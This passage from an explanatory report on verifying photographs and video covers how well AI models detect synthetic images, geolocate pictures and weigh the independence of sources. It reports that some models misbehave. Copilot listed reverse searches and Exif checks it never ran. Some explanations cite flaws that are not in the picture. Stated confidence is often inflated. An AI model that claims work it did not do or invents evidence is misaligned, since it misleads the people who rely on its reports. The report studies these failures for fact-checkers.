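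Half of the labelled examples were synthetic, and the instructions told the models they were taking part in an AI-detection benchmark. Both could lead a model to expect many fakes. H and F don't depend arithmetically on the base rate, but a model may well use a different threshold when a user casually asks about a holiday photograph.

Results for newer generators are worse. Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026), in *Beyond Generation*, tested six models on portraits from seven generators that ranked near the top in December 2025. The models' average accuracy was 81% for portraits from Flux.2 Pro and 50% for portraits from Gemini 3, which is no better than guessing. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 66% on the Gemini 3 portraits. Asking the models to pick the fake from a pair of one real and one synthetic portrait didn't reliably help, and accuracy for Gemini 2.5 fell from 63% to 46%.

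The same study does not support the idea that a Gemini model will detect Google's own SynthID watermark in a picture. Gemini was about 10% less accurate on watermarked pictures than on copies the researchers had altered to try to remove the watermark. They suggest that the watermark may hide some visible flaws. The removal process may instead have added flaws, because it involved passing the pictures through a second generator.

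Models' answers also change with details unrelated to the picture. Kim and colleagues ran their test six times on each model with different sets of four labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. The rate was lowest for claude-fable-5, at 11.4%, and highest for gpt-5.6-terra, at 36.7%. With one set of examples, the score of gpt-5.6-sol fell to 84.5%.

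Part of this is random variation. When the researchers repeated an identical prompt 15 days later, claude-sonnet-4.6 changed 1.5% of its answers and gpt-5.5 changed 9.1%. Changing the examples once altered 6.8% of claude-sonnet-4.6's answers and 11.4% of gpt-5.5's. The examples therefore had a clear effect on claude-sonnet-4.6, but most of the changes in gpt-5.5's answers would have occurred even with the same examples.

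The ratio of 4.4 for claude-fable-5 comes from its worst run. Over the other five runs, its balanced accuracy averaged 91.9%, so it misjudged at most about 16% of the real portraits on average. That implies a ratio of at least 6 for an "AI" verdict. At a 5% base rate, a portrait with that verdict would have about a 25% chance of being AI-generated instead of 19%, so the verdict is still weak evidence.

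### Stated confidence

Most of the June models were hardly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so their confidence percentages were little help to an analyst deciding which verdicts to doubt. llama-4-maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5%, 29 points above its balanced accuracy of 58.3%. The July leaders did better. For gpt-5.6-sol, average confidence and balanced accuracy differed by only 0.1 points, and confidence was 8.5 points higher on correct answers than on mistakes. claude-fable-5's confidence was 9.3 points higher on correct answers.

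These two models also had the best Brier scores for confidence in their own verdicts, 0.070 for claude-fable-5 and 0.073 for gpt-5.6-sol. claude-fable-5 was right about 183 of the 198 portraits, or 92.4%. If every portrait counted equally, it would also have scored 0.070 by stating 92% confidence every time. Doing the same would have given gpt-5.6-sol 0.083. The good scores mostly reflect accurate verdicts, and the models' stated confidence adds little information about which verdicts are wrong.

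Confidence that roughly matches accuracy on a test can also mislead outside it. claude-fable-5's stated confidence averaged about 83%, somewhat below its accuracy on the portraits. If only 5% of the portraits in a stream were synthetic, about 19% of its "AI" verdicts would be right. The model would have to lower its confidence in those verdicts drastically, which it can't do without the base rate.

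*VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) proposes separating the sources of a model's doubt. It trained small open models to give one confidence for what they saw in an image and another for their reasoning about it. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, which falls closer to the lower one. If a model is 90% sure of its reasoning but only 30% sure of what it saw, its overall confidence is 45%, where an ordinary average would be 60%.

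Xiao and colleagues had no labels showing whether the model had seen the training images correctly, so as a substitute they covered 80% of an image and measured how much the model's output changed. A large change suggested that the model was using the image. They combined this measure with how certain the model was of each word in its description. Training cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.421 to 0.098 in a four-billion-parameter model. Most test questions were about mathematics and diagrams, and none of the tests covered forensics.

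In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that the trained models' confidence barely depended on the reasoning it was supposed to assess. They replaced a model's description of the image with a different one and measured its confidence again. For the four-billion-parameter model, confidence stayed almost the same in 82% to 90% of comparisons, up from about 40% before the calibration training. In a larger version the increase was smaller, from 64–73% to 70–79%. Hiding all of the reasoning made both the original and the trained model more confident than hiding three-quarters of it. Confidence didn't consistently fall after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck".

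Yang and colleagues suggest that such a confidence can be well calibrated because a model can learn how often it is right on each type of question and report that figure. The figure is still useful on familiar questions, much as a month's average rainfall is useful to a weather forecaster. It helps little with a portrait from a new generator, where the analyst needs to know whether this particular verdict is sound. Their evidence comes from small open models, mostly on mathematics, so it may not apply to the largest commercial models.

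Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, also found that a model's confidence can change while its answer stays the same. A confidence figure therefore needs its own testing, even when the answers have already been tested.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

Chatbots usually explain their verdicts. In the portrait study, the most common reason, given in 49% of explanations, was that something looked too smooth. Kim and colleagues found that judgments mentioning over-smoothness were 24 points more accurate than the average for all judgments on synthetic portraits, but 78 points less accurate on real photographs. Judgments that mentioned "natural" or "realistic" were 73 points less accurate than average on synthetic portraits and 17 points more accurate on real ones.

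The reversal follows almost automatically from how people and models explain decisions. A model that has answered "AI" describes the skin as too smooth, while one that has answered "real" describes the face as natural. The first description will accompany right answers on synthetic portraits and wrong answers on real ones, whether or not smoothness affected the verdict. An editor who reads "over-smooth skin" therefore learns little more than that the model answered "AI".

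A stricter comparison is between judgments with the same verdict. "AI" verdicts that mentioned over-smoothness were right 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't, and "real" verdicts that mentioned skin texture were right 26 points more often. Some of the reasons models give may therefore be informative. But the comparison pools 19 models, and part of the difference could arise because the more accurate models mention these cues more often.

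The explanations also sounded more certain than they should have. Among the adults, 49% said they had relied on feeling or intuition, while the models' explanations almost never mentioned guessing. One model correctly flagged a portrait but attributed it to StyleGAN2, an old generator that had not produced it.

An explanation can also cite flaws that aren't in the picture. To measure this, Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TriDF*, asked people to mark the visible flaws in synthetic images and video and the audible ones in synthetic speech. They then told models that an item was fake, asked for its flaws, and compared the answers with the human labels. The results for images were:

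| Model | Marked flaws that the model mentioned | Mentioned flaws that nobody had marked | Answers with at least one unmarked flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 54% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 62% | 99.5% |

More than half of the flaws listed in a typical answer were therefore ones the human labellers hadn't marked. Some may have been real flaws that they overlooked, so these figures probably overstate how much the models invented. The models are also about a year old.

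Models that found more of the marked flaws weren't always better at judging whether an image was real. When the models had to decide this for themselves, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 62%, compared with 66% for GPT-5 and 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its answers were about twice as long as other models', which gave it more room to list both real and imaginary flaws. Most models recognised flaws in image quality, such as blocky patches, more easily than impossible anatomy or scenes that don't make sense.

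Salamon and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They checked explanations for ten portraits, with five runs per model, and found no invented flaws. However, only one researcher checked them, and an explanation could count as invented only if the verdict was correct. TriDF's comparison with flaws that people had marked beforehand is the stronger test, although it can't separate flaws the model invented from flaws the annotators missed.

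*EviDet* (2026) describes a way to tie explanations to the evidence. Its detector marks the areas of an image that it relies on, and training tests those marks by keeping or removing the areas and checking how this affects the verdict. A language model then writes the explanation from the marked areas. This is more demanding than showing where a model attended, because a model can attend to an area that doesn't affect its answer.

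A user with an ordinary chatbot can best use its explanation as a list of places to look. Anyone can check whether two tubes merge in a hospital picture, as they did in the fake one of Mitch McConnell. "The skin looks too smooth" gives much less to check, and a phone's beauty filter could produce the same effect. If the flaw the model describes isn't there, the analyst should discard that reason but keep the measured likelihood ratio for the verdict, since the model may have reached the verdict in some other way.

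### What improves a model's verdicts

Moving the threshold helps when a model is sensitive but biased. Suppose a model had the same d′ as claude-fable-5 but a threshold at which it misjudged only 1 real portrait in 66. If the bell-curve assumptions hold, it would still catch about 89% of the synthetic ones, and its "AI" verdict would be about as strong evidence as that of gpt-5.6-sol. To move a threshold, the analyst needs a graded score as well as a yes or no. The analyst can get one from the model's stated confidence by treating a confident "AI" as the highest score and a confident "real" as the lowest.

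A model's yes-or-no answer can leave out much of what it detects, as a small experiment with text shows. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. No model identified more than 16% of the AI messages as AI. Yet when Claude Opus 4.6 rated its confidence that a message came from an AI, it rated a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. A lower threshold on those ratings would have caught many of the AI messages that its yes-or-no answers missed.

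Telling the model the base rate is a less dependable way to move the threshold. Laubrock told open models that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. By Bayes' rule, raising the rate from 20% to 80% should multiply the odds of "AI" by 16 for every text. Models with only initial training adjusted too little, and most models further trained as assistants adjusted too much. It is safer to keep the prompt fixed and apply the base rate afterwards with the odds formula. Changing the threshold can't fix a model whose d′ is zero or negative. Several models in Laubrock's tests had this problem, rating human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

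Recalibration replaces the model's stated percentage with a measured one. The analyst calculates likelihood ratios from labelled items, as with a detector's scores, one for each combination of verdict and stated confidence. This works with closed commercial models, even if the stated confidence is meaningless on its own. The labelled items have to resemble the incoming ones, and the analyst has to repeat the process whenever the model or the prompt changes. To show that the model wrongly labels fewer than 1% of real pictures as synthetic, the analyst would have to test it on about 300 real pictures and find no errors.

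Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can use them to estimate how reliable its answers are. *Grounded or Guessing?*, another 2026 paper by Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, trained a small program to predict from those calculations whether a model would answer correctly. The program learned from 20,000 labelled questions and from the model's calculations when a black rectangle replaced the image. Across five open models, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 7 percentage points, compared with 28 when the models rated their own answers. A similar program without the black images had a gap of 9 points, so most of the improvement came from the labelled questions and the internal access. Users of closed models don't have that access, and the tests involved general, medical and financial questions, not forgeries.

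Repeated runs reduce the effect of chance. Repeating an identical prompt is informative for a model like gpt-5.5, which changed 9% of its answers. With claude-sonnet-4.6, the same prompt mostly returns the same answers, so the analyst would have to vary the labelled examples. The share of runs that return "AI" can also serve as a graded score, so a newsroom could require five out of six before it treats a picture as suspect. Each extra run adds to the cost. A biased model will also often repeat the same mistake, so the newsroom should count how often real pictures trigger the five-out-of-six rule before relying on it.

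## Tracing an image to its place, date and first publication

To catch genuine footage with a false caption, such as the three-year-old video of another town's flood, an analyst has to look for earlier copies, work out where and when it was filmed, and find out who published it first.

### What each step can rule out

Tracing works mainly by elimination. A single firm mismatch can refute a caption, while a match usually leaves other explanations open.

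| Step | Hypothesis it tests | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Find earlier copies | The footage is new | A copy that somebody published before the event |
| Read the metadata | The camera recorded it at the stated time and place | A conflicting time or position, if the clock was right and nobody edited the data |
| Match landmarks and signs to maps | The scene is the stated place | A fixed feature that the stated place lacks |
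| Check shadows, weather and known events | The scene is from the stated date | Something impossible on that date, such as dry streets during recorded heavy rain |
| Identify the uploader | The person who posted it also filmed it | An earlier upload by someone else, or proof that the person was elsewhere |

The quickest check is usually to look for earlier copies. If the flood video was online three years ago, it can't show last night's flood. The analyst should still check the date of the copy, because a publisher can add a new picture to an old page. An automated pipeline in *Fact-Checking at Scale* (2025) runs a reverse image search on a video's main frames and chooses the oldest source when there is a tie. That is a sensible default, but the oldest copy a search finds may not be the first, because it could have come from a private chat group.

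According to an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network, most images that open-source researchers work with have no Exif metadata, because many social media platforms remove it on upload. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* advises checking the original file instead of a screenshot. A signed origin record is better evidence where one exists.

Geolocation means using what a picture shows to work out where it was taken. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the world champion of the geography game GeoGuessr, located a rural road. A red hipped roof and white walls suggested Spain or Portugal, and what looked like eucalyptus trees narrowed that to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia. An analyst would then compare the road with maps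 and satellite pictures to find the exact spot.

Shadows can rule out a date. Suppose a caption dates a photograph of the clean-up outside the town hall to 21 December. A three-metre lamp-post casts a six-metre shadow on level ground, so the sun was about 27° above the horizon (the angle whose tangent is 3/6). At 52° north, the sun never climbs above about 15° on that date, so the shadow would have been at least 11 metres long. Either the date or the place is wrong. The shadow isn't enough to establish the true date, because it would fit a June evening as well as a March morning. *TimeSpot* (2026), a test of how well models infer time and place from photographs, similarly uses automated checks of whether the month fits the season in that hemisphere and whether the daylight fits the time and location.

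Identifying the uploader can also lead to better evidence. Someone who filmed the flood, unlike someone who copied the clip from another account, can usually supply the original file and other shots from the same few minutes.

### Matching pixels and matching descriptions

A reverse image search engine, such as Google's or TinEye, turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a digital fingerprint and looks for matches in its index. CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that most of the chatbots in a 2025 test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism instead described the picture in words, searched the web for those words, and refined the search as they went.

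A description leaves out most of what makes a photograph unique. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a photograph of a house in Morocco after the September 2023 earthquake for one of a kitchen in Kharkiv, Ukraine, damaged by shelling. Both photographs show a partly collapsed kitchen ceiling. Suppose an index holds ten million news photographs and one in 100,000 fits the description "partly collapsed kitchen ceiling". About a hundred would match, and the description alone couldn't identify the right one.

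Searching for news articles with a machine-written caption can lose details that show where a photograph was taken. *NewsRECON* (Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues, 2026) tested this on photographs from The New York Times. In one method, a small open model called Qwen2.5-VL wrote a news caption for each photograph, and a program looked for articles with similar captions. The top article gave the exact location 11.4% of the time. A second method, which compared the photograph itself with the articles' captions and locations, got 30.0%. Some of that gap may come from training, since the researchers had trained the second method on photographs from the same collection. But Qwen2.5-VL got 32.5% when they asked it directly for the location, so it had recognised many places that its captions left out. The researchers blamed most of the first method's errors on captions that were too generic. None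 of these methods got more than 5% of exact dates right.

Text searches can find a video's source more often than reverse image search does. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) submitted 16 frames from each of 222 manipulated videos to Google Lens, which found the source video for only 26% of them, even with up to 160 links to check per video. Models that wrote text queries and examined at most six candidate videos found the source for 23% to 60%, with GPT-5.5 doing best. Search engines index a video's cover image but often not the frames inside it, whereas its title and description may name the event.

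Unlike the caption method, these models also compared frames from each candidate video with frames from the manipulated one after every text search, and discarded candidates that didn't match. Text search is a reasonable way to find candidates as long as an image comparison follows. A similar comparison would probably have told the two kitchens apart.

Text search also finds reporting on the event itself, which may settle the claim even if no copy of the picture turns up. In *RW-Post* (2026), disabling text search lowered a fact-checking system's score for correct verdicts from 0.629 to 0.469 out of 1, while disabling image search lowered it only to 0.603. An analyst should therefore run both.

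### The Tow Center test

The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by photojournalists from prominent agencies. The chatbots were ChatGPT with o4-mini-high, ChatGPT with GPT-5 Thinking, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The researchers asked whether each picture was real, who took it, and where and when. A fact-checker could have found all of this fairly quickly by following links from a reverse image search.

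Of 280 queries, only 14 produced the correct location, date and photographer, a success rate of 5%. GPT-5 succeeded just over a quarter of the time. If each model received 40 of the queries, GPT-5 would account for about 11 of the 14 successes and the other six models for about three in total. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and return pages containing the photograph, which CJR suggests partly explains its better results. The models did best on location, worse on date and worst on the photographer. The slower "deep research" modes produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

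One photograph showed people walking through flooded streets in Valencia, Spain, on 30 October 2024. Perplexity used a Spanish-looking number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water to identify the flood, then searched for photographers who had covered it. It got the place, date and photographer right, but this was its only complete success in ten photographs. Grok identified many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a shirt that read "Venice Beach", and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Once a model got the place wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

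Every model classified at least one of these ten genuine photographs as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high misclassified six. Sometimes a model classified a screenshot of a photograph as genuine but a downloaded copy as AI-generated, or the reverse.

Copilot's answer about a photograph of the Myanmar earthquake listed checks that Copilot hadn't done: extracting Exif data, running the picture through Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex, using a tool that locates pictures by their shadows, and searching US copyright records. The uploaded screenshot had no Exif data to extract. Copilot wrongly concluded that John Smith had taken the picture on 23 June 2025 at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. An invented list of agreeing checks is more harmful than a plain wrong guess, because such a list would normally be persuasive. A user should count a check only if the answer links to a page that they can open,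 or if a log shows that the tool ran.

The test used only ten photographs and no fakes, so a chatbot that called every image real would have scored perfectly on authenticity. All ten had been widely published, which makes them much easier to find with reverse image search than footage a bystander has just uploaded. The models tested are also more than a year old.

### Newer models with search

In June 2026, Yu and colleagues tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In some of the test videos, professional editors had reordered, cut or spliced real footage, and in others the researchers had used AI to swap faces or insert objects and scenes. They kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to detect from the video alone. For each video, the models had to find the source online and explain three to five false points.

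GPT-5.5 did best, identifying 61% of the false points, but it explained only 43% of the videos completely. On a sample of 54 videos, three researchers with video-editing experience and web search found 58% of the points and fully explained 37% of the videos. Their strengths were very different:

| Kind of manipulation | False points found by GPT-5.5 | False points found by people |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, scenes or objects made with AI | 11–17% | 65% |
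| Footage spliced from several real videos | 82–99% | 48% |

The ranges for GPT-5.5 cover three types of manipulation in each row. The human figures come from only 18 videos per row, but the gaps are wide enough to suggest that a person and a model would catch more together than either alone.

More searching didn't always help. With up to six rounds of search, one model found the source of a first-aid video and identified all three face swaps. With eight rounds, it also found an unrelated Red Cross tutorial, compared the video with it, and identified only one swap. Models often stopped as soon as they found a matching source, without checking that it explained what had changed.

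In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the models 60 authentic videos. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly flagged 10 of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each flagged 3. Neither Claude model flagged any of the ten clips of accidents, disasters and other live scenes, but with so few clips, the true false-alarm rate could still be above 25%. These results look better than the Tow Center's, but the tasks differ too much to measure the improvement. Models still get locations wrong. In 2026 Full Fact recorded Grok describing a fire near Glasgow Central station as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv.

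### How precisely models can place a photograph

Geolocation from visual clues is most useful when a picture has no other copies online, and models have done much better at this task. In June 2025 Bellingcat, which investigates using public material, ran 500 tests comparing models from several companies with Google Lens, using 25 of its staff's own holiday photographs. OpenAI's o4-mini-high came first, while Google Lens beat most of the other models. This is the same model that called six of ten genuine news photographs AI-generated, so a model's skill at locating photographs is no guide to its skill at recognising genuine ones.

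GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Bellingcat repeated the test two months later with 24 models. Bellingcat left out five photographs that it had since published and scored answers from 0 to 10, with 10 for a specific and accurate place such as a neighbourhood or trail. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, even in its most expensive version, so newer models aren't always better. One photograph showed a Ferris wheel beyond the dunes at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models identified the country but not the town, and many answered Scheveningen, a resort whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of GPT-5 answered France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Checking a map or a few photographs of Scheveningen would have ruled it out.

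Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 6,000 Flickr photographs and no search or other tools. Half of Claude Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km of the true location, and 23.7% were within 1 km. Champion GeoGuessr players had a median error of 151 km in an earlier study, although they were looking at street-level panoramas. An analyst could use a guess with a 37 km error to challenge a caption that names the wrong country, but not to tell the flooded town from the next one along the river.

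Familiar names still misled some models. Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town. A better-known pub of that name in New Zealand misled two other Claude models, which chose Wellington and Melbourne. Like Grok with the Venice Beach shirt, they gave a name too much weight.

Test scores may also overstate how well models will place new pictures. *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that models may have trained on public test photographs, and that street-view images differ from what people photograph in a crisis. Anthropic found a similar spread of errors on photographs from after its models' training data ended, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for its results. Accuracy also varies by region (*From Pixels to Places*, 2025), so a worldwide average may not apply to a particular war or flood.

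Models are less dependable at explaining a location than at naming it. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' explanations with 800 written by expert GeoGuessr players for 500 scenes. The best model located 90% of the scenes correctly and the experts 96%, but the models' explanations were often vague and sometimes described things that weren't in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, believes that models recognise a place first and look for supporting evidence afterwards. The place name a model gives is a good lead, but an analyst has to check each clue in the picture and on a map before citing it.

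### Agents with search and mapping tools

Some newer systems let a model run those checks itself. *GEO-Detective* (2025) and *REVERSE* (2026) send the picture, or part of it, to an image search engine instead of describing it. *Thinking with Map* (2026) gives a model place search, street maps and satellite maps, so it can check whether a suspected street has a church beside a bridge.

These tools don't yet routinely find exact locations. *GeoVista* (2025) describes an open model that can zoom into a picture and search the web. According to The Decoder's *GeoVista brings open source AI geolocation to near parity*, the model named the right city for 72.7% of images in its developers' own test, compared with 67.1% for GPT-5 and 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It did far worse on another test set, PAVED. The table gives results from *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground* (2026), including those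 for GeoCLIP, an older model that matches pictures to coordinates without searching.

| System | Within 500 m | Within 2 km | Within 25 km | Within 750 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoCLIP | 2.6% | 7.5% | 24.5% | 59.3% |
| GeoVista | 1.6% | 6.7% | 39.2% | 63.3% |
| Thinking with Map | 3.7% | 9.7% | 40.5% | 70.6% |

Thinking with Map was the most accurate of the three at every distance, but it missed by more than 2 km nine times out of ten. An analyst can use such a system to choose which area to search, but has to match the buildings to a map before confirming an address.

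Search results can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Tonglet and colleagues examined 50 photographs for which they had given Qwen2.5-VL three retrieved news articles. With the articles, the model corrected five wrong locations but got six wrong that it had gotten right without them, although its accuracy rose slightly over the full test. *EviScene* (2026) should reduce this problem by requiring its agent to treat search results only as candidates, and to read the page or compare the images before citing one.

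### When a failed search is evidence

GPT-5 labeled a Reuters photographer's picture of destruction in Gaza as AI-generated, partly because it hadn't found the picture at any reputable news outlet or photo agency. Its reasoning was that such a striking scene would probably have appeared in the press. That would have been reasonable after a thorough search, but the picture had appeared there and GPT-5's search had missed it.

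How much a failed search proves depends on how often that kind of search finds pictures that are online. Tonglet and colleagues ran reverse image searches on 624 news images from fact-checking articles and got no web pages for 172 of them. If that rate applies to published photographs in general, about 28% of them would produce a failed search. Even if invented pictures never produced a match, a failed search would then be at most about 3.6 times (1/0.28) as likely for an invented picture as for a published one. That would raise a 20% probability that the picture is invented to about 47%. For video frames in Google Lens, which found 26% of sources, the ratio is at most about 1.4 (1/0.74).

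Those limits assume that a genuine item would already be online. If a resident has just filmed the flood and posted the clip, no earlier copy exists, and a search will fail just as it would for a freshly generated clip. It therefore can't help to separate the two. It does make an old clip with a new caption less likely, because a search would sometimes have found the original. Suppose the analyst starts with the chances in the first column, and the search finds old photographs 72% of the time and old videos 26% of the time:

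| Explanation | Before the search | No earlier copy of a photograph | No earlier copy of a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and genuine | 50% | 70% | 56% |
| Old, with a new caption | 40% | 16% | 33% |
| Newly generated | 10% | 14% | 11% |

The failed search makes it more likely that the item is genuine. It also slightly raises the chance that the item was generated, but a genuine item is still five times as likely as a generated one. A chatbot that answers "no matches, so probably AI" ignores the larger rise in the chance that the item is genuine.

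A failed search is strong evidence against a claim that implies publication. Suppose someone credits a picture of a heavily covered event to a news agency whose archive is complete, and an image search of that archive finds 95% of the agency's pictures. Failing to find this one is about 20 times more likely if the credit is false than if it is true, which lowers a 50% belief in the credit to about 5%. This is evidence that the agency didn't publish the picture, but someone else may still have taken it at the event. The analyst has to search with the picture itself, because a search for a description could easily miss a photograph that is in the archive.

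## Corroboration and the independence of sources

Even if a search finds no earlier copy of the clip of water on the town hall steps, the analyst needs other evidence that it shows last night's flood. A second video, a neighbour's account or a council notice might provide it. But many items that look like second sources are copies of the first, or come from the same person.

### What a second report adds

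Suppose two residents each post that water reached the hall. Each would post this with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false, so one post has a likelihood ratio of 5. If they post independently, the chance that both post is 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) if the water reached the hall and 0.01 (0.1 × 0.1) if it did not. The likelihood ratio for the pair is therefore 25, the product of the two individual ratios.

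Now suppose the second resident copies the first half the time and otherwise decides independently. Once the first post exists, the chance of the second is 0.75 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) if the water reached the hall and 0.55 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) if it did not. The second post's ratio is only about 1.4, and the pair's ratio falls to about 6.8. The table starts from a 20% probability that the water reached the hall.

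| How often the second resident copies | Ratio for the pair | Belief after both posts |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 25 | 86% |
| One time in ten | 14.5 | 78% |
| Half the time | 6.8 | 63% |
| Always | 5 | 56% |

Even occasional copying makes a false second post much more likely. Copying one time in ten raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.19, but it raises the chance of a true second post only from 0.5 to 0.55. The bottom row covers reposts, where a thousand accounts sharing one upload count as one source.

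Two residents' reports that floodwater reached a hall are dependent if one report makes the other more likely even when we already know whether the water got there. Agreement alone doesn't make them dependent, since honest witnesses to a real flood will tend to agree. Reports can also be dependent without copying, for example if both residents mistook the same reflection on wet paving for floodwater.

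Many sources are partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for measurements with normally distributed errors: k sources whose errors have correlation ρ are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. If ten people estimate the water's depth from one photograph and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their estimates are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more people could never raise that above 2.

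Shao and colleagues calculated that when yes-or-no reports are each right 65% of the time, three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. A rule to count each source once is therefore too strict in many cases. When the researchers gave this rule to claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol in cases where the reports were independent, both models followed it almost perfectly. Their estimates had been nearly exact without the rule, and following it made them wrong by about 21 percentage points in a typical case. An analyst should apply the rule to reposts but not to three different clips from one witness, which all depend on her honesty but may each show something new.

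### Testing whether footage is independent

It helps to ask how each new item could exist if the first clip were false. The table lists differences that make a shared error less likely, along with ways to check them.

| Difference | How to test it | What could still link the items |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and angle | Check that near and far objects shift against each other, and that a passing van appears in both videos at the same moment | One video is a crop or mirror image of the other, or a generator made it from a frame of the other |
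| Uploader | Ask each person for the original file and for shots taken just before and after | One person runs both accounts, or both people got the clip from a group chat |
| Type of sensor | Get the satellite image or river-gauge reading from its operator, with its time and position | The operator's caption relies on the same news report |
| Witness | Ask what happened before showing the clip | The witness has already seen the clip online |

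The test for the van is useful because a forger would have to make moving details agree across two viewpoints. But a different angle alone no longer proves there was a second camera, because current video generators can start from a real photograph of the scene. An uploader can't easily influence a satellite, but clouds may block its view and it may pass hours after the water has gone. A satellite picture from an anonymous post needs the same checks as any other picture.

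### False confirmation from generated documents

Someone who has generated a flood clip can also generate a council evacuation notice and a screenshot of a news alert. Suppose, using invented figures, that the council publishes a notice in 60% of floods that reach the hall. If a false notice appears only 1% of the time when there is no such flood, a picture of a notice has a likelihood ratio of 60. But if people who fake flood clips also fake a notice 30% of the time, the ratio is only 2 when the alternative is that the clip is fake. Analysts therefore can't treat the notice as independent of the clip.

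In *SYNCRED-BENCH*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of persuasiveness "synthetic credibility". A generated image can imitate both an authoritative format, such as an official notice, and the marks that real documents pick up in circulation, such as scanner shadows or glare on a photographed screen. To test whether models could recognise such images, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to make 600 in English and Chinese, 100 in each of six groups: news layouts, official notices, app and web pages, certificates and receipts, charts, and exam or admission papers. They also collected 450 real images of similar kinds to measure false alarms.

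The 15 multimodal models flagged an average of 31.2% of the synthetic images and 17.1% of the real ones. With false alarms limited to 5%, they detected an average of 10.5% of the synthetic images. Three commercial detectors averaged 57.6% under the same limit, while three open-source detectors averaged less than 5%. Twenty university students judged a sample of 100 synthetic and 100 real images, with five students judging each image.

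| Judge | Synthetic flagged | Real flagged | Ratio for a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hive AI, a commercial detector | 75.2% | 0.9% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.5% | 4.0% | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 0.4% | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.5% | 2.4% | 4.8 |
| Students, majority of five | 63% | 27% | 2.3 |

Hive AI's ratio depends on only four false alarms. Yang and colleagues also give a false-alarm rate of 5% for Claude Opus 4.6, which would lower Claude's ratio to 14. A flag from Gemini 3.1 Pro was fairly strong evidence that a notice was synthetic, but a pass was almost no evidence that it was real, and would lower an analyst's suspicion only from 50% to 47%.

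When models missed a synthetic image, 66% of their explanations cited its structured layout as a sign of authenticity, and 61% cited features typical of a screenshot or app. The closed-source models' detection rate was about 11 percentage points lower for images that imitated a photographed screen than for clean renderings. All the synthetic images came from one generator, so these rates may not apply to others. The test covers only whether models can identify an image's origin, not whether a notice is accurate.

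An analyst can often avoid judging the image by asking the council whether it issued the notice, or by finding the notice on the council's website. The analyst should get the council's contact details from somewhere other than the image.

### Rewritten news and circular sourcing

News stories can also look more independent than they are. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English news articles from 2017–2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches inspected came from news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles that could have matched.

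Their software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that AI models had reworded. Checking for new names separated these rewrites from 100 independent reports almost perfectly, because an independent report usually mentions people, places or organisations that the earlier one doesn't. But the check recognised only 17% of the articles that newsrooms had derived from a shared source, and a rewriter can evade it by inventing extra names.

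Metales and colleagues tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They showed four models false statements about invented people, supported by reports from invented outlets. No model accepted more than 1% of the statements when they were shown without a report. The table gives the share the models accepted when reports were included.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, marked as one source |
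|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

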